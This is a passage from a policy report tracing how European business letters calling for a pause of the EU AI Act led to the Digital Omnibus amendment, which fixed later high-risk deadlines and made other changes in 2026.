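| EU AI Champions Initiative, 3 July 2025 | High-risk and GPAI duties | Two years after the original dates | Simplification during the pause |
| Start-up founders and investors, 30 June 2025 | The rollout of the Act | Until the rules are clear | A "workable implementation plan" |
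| European DIGITAL SME Alliance, undated | High-risk duties only | August 2027 at the earliest, and six months after the tools are ready | None requested |
| EDRi and 51 others, 9 July 2025 | Nothing | No delay | No reopening of the Act |
| Heads of Siemens and SAP, July 2025 | A pause alone would not be enough, in Busch's view | No date given | Revision of the AI Act and the EU's data rules |

Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted the start-up letter within days of Ulf Kristersson's call for a pause. Close to 30 people backed it, including Anton Osika of the software company Lovable and the investor Harry Stebbings, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Later reports quoted its best-known phrase, "a rushed ticking time bomb", out of context. The signatories were describing a rushed implementation plan, which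 they contrasted with a workable one, and not the law itself. They feared that countries would apply the GPAI rules inconsistently, which would favour well-funded American companies over small European ones, as Verdict (2025) reported. The pause they wanted had no fixed end. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) summarised it as lasting until there was legal clarity. That is difficult to define, and people could easily dispute whether it had been reached.

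The European DIGITAL SME Alliance made the request that best fits the evidence on standards. It asked the Commission for no change to the GPAI duties and tied the delay for high-risk systems to the readiness of the tools. Its undated letter probably predates the delay that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, since it doesn't mention that proposal. According to the letter, only 15 of the 45 required technical standards had come out, and only one member state had a working "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies can test AI systems.

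The weakness is that a single late standard could hold up all the duties, because the Alliance wanted to wait until "all relevant standards, regulatory sandboxes, and related guidance" were fully operational. Companies help to write the standards, and some would benefit from delays. A cut-off date would have limited that risk, but the Alliance set only an earliest date.

EDRi and its co-signatories, including Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC, opposed any delay. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and they wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before any proposal. They also feared that even "targeted changes" would grow, as they had with the sustainability laws, and that precedent gives their fear some weight. But they offered little to a company that would have to meet the high-risk rules in August 2026 without standards.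 They only urged the Commission to concentrate on implementation and to set up the Act's advisory forum, which was meant to give civil society a formal voice.

Busch and Klein, by contrast, objected that the letter did not go far enough, in a joint interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that Reuters reported on 13 July. They wanted a new framework for AI and reform of Europe's data rules before any large investment in data centres. Busch called the Data Act, which governs how companies share and use data, "toxic" for digital business models.

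Busch also said he had declined to sign a letter asking for a delay because it did not go far enough. He most likely meant the EU AI Champions Initiative's letter, since Siemens had backed the Initiative at its launch. Revill described the letter Busch declined to sign as coming from companies including Alphabet and Meta, but those two companies signed neither of the two open letters published that week. osna.fm attributed it to "various industry representatives". Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* mentions the request from 46 European chief executives and a letter from Google and Meta in consecutive sentences, as if they were separate.

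According to osna.fm, Busch saw no point in pausing the law only to bring in a stricter version later, and wanted legislators to use the time to revise it. The signatories had also asked for simplification, so he differed from them mainly in rejecting a pause that did not guarantee it. In 2026 he, Klein and other industrial leaders demanded a radical simplification of the EU's digital rules, as heise online reported in *Wake-up call from industry*.

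## How did the Commission respond, and what happened to the deadlines?

At the European Commission's press briefing on 4 July 2025, a Bloomberg journalist asked when the Commission would decide whether to stop the clock. Regnier replied that he had seen "a lot of letters" on the subject and said, "There is no stop the clock." He also ruled out a grace period and a pause. He said that Parliament and Council had written the deadlines into law, that the Commission had to enforce them, and that there was "very little we can do about it".

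His answer did not address the actual request, which was for the Commission to propose new deadlines.

He did offer companies some help. Those that signed the Code of Practice could discuss with the Commission when their commitments would start, possibly at the end of the year. A new service desk would answer questions about the AI Act, and a simplification package would follow later in 2025. None of this changed the legal duties, and little of it was new. The service desk had been in preparation since April, according to IAPP, and the business leaders had mentioned the coming package in their letter.

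Minutes after Regnier ruled out a pause, another journalist asked him about Virkkunen, who had said in an interview that week that a decision on the delay was still to come. Regnier said he would "of course confirm" what she said, but only in the sense that she was listening to industry. The journalist asked again whether there would be a decision the following month. Regnier declined to say that the matter was closed, answering, "We'll take it from there."

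Only some reports mentioned the ambiguity. *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025), published by Reuters, covered only the refusal. Agence Europe wrote that the Commission was not opening the door to a "generalised" grace period "at this stage". According to IAPP, a second Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that all options remained open for the simplification package. A month later, *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described companies as in "regulatory limbo", with a decision on the high-risk rules expected no earlier than September.

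### A written reply, the "detailed proposals" and meetings

Neither side appears to have published any written reply from the Commission to the letter. The EU AI Champions Initiative's website has the letter, but no reply and none of the "detailed proposals" that the signatories said they had developed. Outsiders can therefore compare the later law with the two-year delay the signatories requested, but not with the specific simplifications they wanted.

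Meetings are easier to trace. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only lobbyists in the EU's Transparency Register and have had to publish the meetings and minutes, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026). Most documented contacts with the Commission were with individual signatories, and several took place before the letter. Virkkunen met ASML in Paris and Mistral in Davos during her first months in office, Euronews reported in March 2025.

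In November 2025, Clément Pouré requested the Commission's documents on three other meetings with Mistral AI (*Meetings with Mistral AI*). Séjourné, one of the letter's addressees, had met the company on 21 March. Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, met it on 10 October, and Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, met it on 16 October. The Commission released minutes of the Zaharieva meeting and a briefing prepared for McGrath. Nothing in the request or in the titles of these documents links the meetings to the letter. It is unclear whether the Initiative met the Commission to discuss the letter.

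MP of the Week's *Michael McNamara* (2026), a page compiled from European Parliament records, lists a meeting between General Catalyst and McNamara on 23 April 2026. The entry marks the firm as present in the Transparency Register. McNamara, an Irish MEP, was a rapporteur, or lead negotiator, for the amendment to the AI Act, but he declared the meeting under a companion proposal on data rules.

He also met several signatories. He discussed the AI Act with Black Forest Labs in April 2025, met Mistral five days after the letter, and spoke to a Philips delegation about the digital omnibus a week after the Commission proposed it. The entries give only dates and subjects, so they don't show what the companies asked for or whether they persuaded him. IAPP reported that in July 2025 he considered a delay "acceptable" but thought a long one could make the law lose the momentum it needed to work.

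### From refusal to proposal

In mid-September, Mario Draghi, whose report on competitiveness the signatories had cited, called for a pause. He said he was concerned about unknown risks, which the letter had not raised as a concern. *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that on 22 September Yvo Volman, a director in the Commission's digital department, told MEPs that "an overall moratorium on the AI Act" was not under consideration.

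The word "overall" left open the possibility of a partial pause. When asked whether he was ruling that out too, Volman said only that the Commission was focused on helping companies make the rules work in practice, IAPP reported. Politico had just reported that officials were considering delaying the high-risk rules by six or 12 months.

Virkkunen was more open on 11 November, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. She said the standards had to be ready "one year before the next phase", due in August 2026, and they were not. The Commission was therefore planning "targeted amendments" to create legal certainty, though she would not say whether they included a pause. Kroet, in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, added that the Commission had repeatedly denied giving in to outside pressure. That pressure included US President Donald Trump's threat in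 August to impose tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies.

The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November. The proposal was meant to address "specific implementation challenges" and lighten the regulatory burden, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

The proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other compliance tools. The Annex III rules, which cover uses such as recruitment software, would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that these tools were available, and the Annex I rules would apply 12 months after. Without that confirmation, the Annex III rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules from 2 August 2028.

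The proposal was closer to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's request than to the letter's, because the length of the delay depended on the tools. Unlike the Alliance's request, it set a final cut-off. It did not postpone the duties of GPAI providers or change the Act's risk categories or main obligations, as *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains.

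*European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reports that experts and MEPs regretted the retreat from rules that legislators had adopted only a year earlier. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli objected that the Commission could have proposed a separate "quick fix" to the application dates, which Parliament and Council might have approved within a couple of months. Instead, the Commission put the delay in the same proposal as other changes, which forced them to negotiate everything before August 2026. She also considered the missing national enforcement authorities a bigger obstacle than the missing standards.

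### From proposal to law

In December 2025, national governments complained that the link to readiness lacked clear criteria and made the start of the rules hard to predict, according to MLex's *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*. Companies would have had to plan around a Commission decision that could come at any time, with as little as six months' notice for Annex III systems.

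The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Parliament followed on 26 March, with 569 votes in favour, 45 against and 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). The size of the majority is striking given MEPs' earlier doubts. IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* describes an earlier committee hearing on the Commission's digital proposals, where the lead negotiators discussed concerns about who would benefit from the changes.

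Both institutions were under pressure to finish before 2 August 2026, when the original high-risk rules would otherwise apply. *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, warned that this would probably happen before the supporting standards existed. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, which Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus on AI* described as a mix of "pragmatic timeline extensions", focused simplification and a few policy changes.

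EU lawmakers replaced the proposed link between the deadlines and the readiness of standards with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. They chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This gave companies a date to plan for and meant the rules would not apply sooner if standards were ready early. Neither version protected companies against late standards, because the Commission's latest dates would also have applied whether or not the standards were ready.

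Parliament approved the agreement on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, 222 days after the Commission's proposal. The delay to the sustainability laws had taken 47 days. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III rules would have applied. The Commission's parallel proposals on data protection, cybersecurity and data sharing were still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

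Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected" to delays in the standards and in the national arrangements for supervising the Act and certifying systems. Legislators added that consultations had shown a need for further measures to make compliance easier and clearer, "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. According to recital 40, keeping the August 2026 date risked increasing costs significantly.

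The first of these causes was also the signatories' best-supported complaint. Recital 2 gives equal weight to member states' own delays, which the letter did not mention. It does not mention global competition, but legislators cited competitiveness elsewhere in the text when they asked for standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together.

### The request and the result

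| Obligations | Original date | Date sought in the letter | Date after the amendment | Delay granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI providers | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 of 24 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Unclear (2 August 2029 if included) | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

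The signatories got two-thirds of the delay they wanted for the Annex III rules and none for the rules on GPAI models. The Commission's power to fine GPAI providers also began on schedule. Companies got a one-year delay for AI in regulated products, which the letter had not clearly requested.

The extra time matters more than the table suggests, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. According to recital 39, the exemption covers a type and model of system, not only the individual units already sold. If a company sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities,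 however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

Other parts of the Act still applied from 2 August 2026. Companies now have to tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems, and providers of new generative systems have to mark their output as AI-generated. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking, a four-month delay.

### Changes beyond the dates

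The signatories had complained about overlapping rules, which legislators then addressed. For most products in Annex I, including medical devices, they told the Commission to identify where a product's own safety law already offers equivalent protection. The Commission can then limit the matching AI Act requirements through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers that Parliament and Council gave it. These acts are due by 2 August 2027, according to A&O Shearman. Until they appear, a company such as Philips cannot know which duplicate requirements the Commission will limit.

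Legislators gave machinery makers a clearer solution by moving machinery to the other part of Annex I. The German open letter of March 2026 had opposed this approach as fragmentation, but legislators used it only for machinery. The Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

They also addressed the shortage of qualified certifiers, known as notified bodies. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies that already certify products under sector law may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products while they wait for designation under the AI Act. Notified bodies can also apply for designation under sector law and the AI Act at the same time.

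The new definition of a "safety component" could take some systems out of the high-risk category. AI inside a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, and the European Union's legislators concluded that the old definition risked covering too many systems. Under the new definition, software is not a safety component merely because it assists users, improves performance or adds convenience. This exclusion does not apply if a failure of the software would endanger health or safety. In a lift, a program that only shortens waiting times would normally be excluded, but one that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component.

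Legislators extended concessions for small firms, such as simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. Airbus and BNP Paribas, two of the letter's best-known signatories, are far too big to qualify. However, all companies benefit from a softer duty on AI literacy, which now requires them to take measures to support rather than ensure their staff's understanding of AI.

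The Act became stricter in other respects. White & Case notes that the AI Office gained wider powers over AI systems that a GPAI provider builds on its own models, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

Legislators also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The signatories had not asked for either ban. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. They apply to systems designed for the purpose, such as "nudification" apps. They also apply to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Signatories whose systems generate or edit images, such as Black Forest Labs, now need to check whether the bans cover those systems.

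### Verdicts on the law

Corporate lawyers mostly welcomed the fixed dates. White & Case said the law brought "welcome certainty", but warned that the delay "does not materially reduce the work required".

Some campaigners saw the whole project as a gift to large American technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's digital proposals with industry position papers and found close matches, especially on data protection. It also reported that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. The matches show that companies got changes they wanted, but cannot prove that their lobbying caused them. The analysis dates from January 2026, before Parliament and Council added the bans and fixed the dates.

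The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit organisation, was less hostile to simplification. It agreed that complicated rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance teams, over start-ups and civil society groups. But it objected that "a delay is not a solution" while standards are incomplete and certifiers are scarce. It praised the new ban on intimate imagery as an example of legislators identifying and acting on a real problem.

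Raposo, who by contrast thinks the Act regulates too much, reached a similar conclusion, writing that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She argues that the Act's faults lie in its design. One set of standards has to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may mean little in another. A GPAI model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that she says only a few leading developers can assess with confidence. Companies that join a regulatory sandbox get some protection from fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. She welcomed the new ban and wished legislators had taken the same approach to the rest of the law.

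Her criticism is strongest on standards. A provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027, and the law has no mechanism for a further delay. She gives less weight to changes to the rules themselves, and does not discuss the new definition of a safety component or the separate treatment of machinery. For some manufacturers, these may matter more than the extra year.
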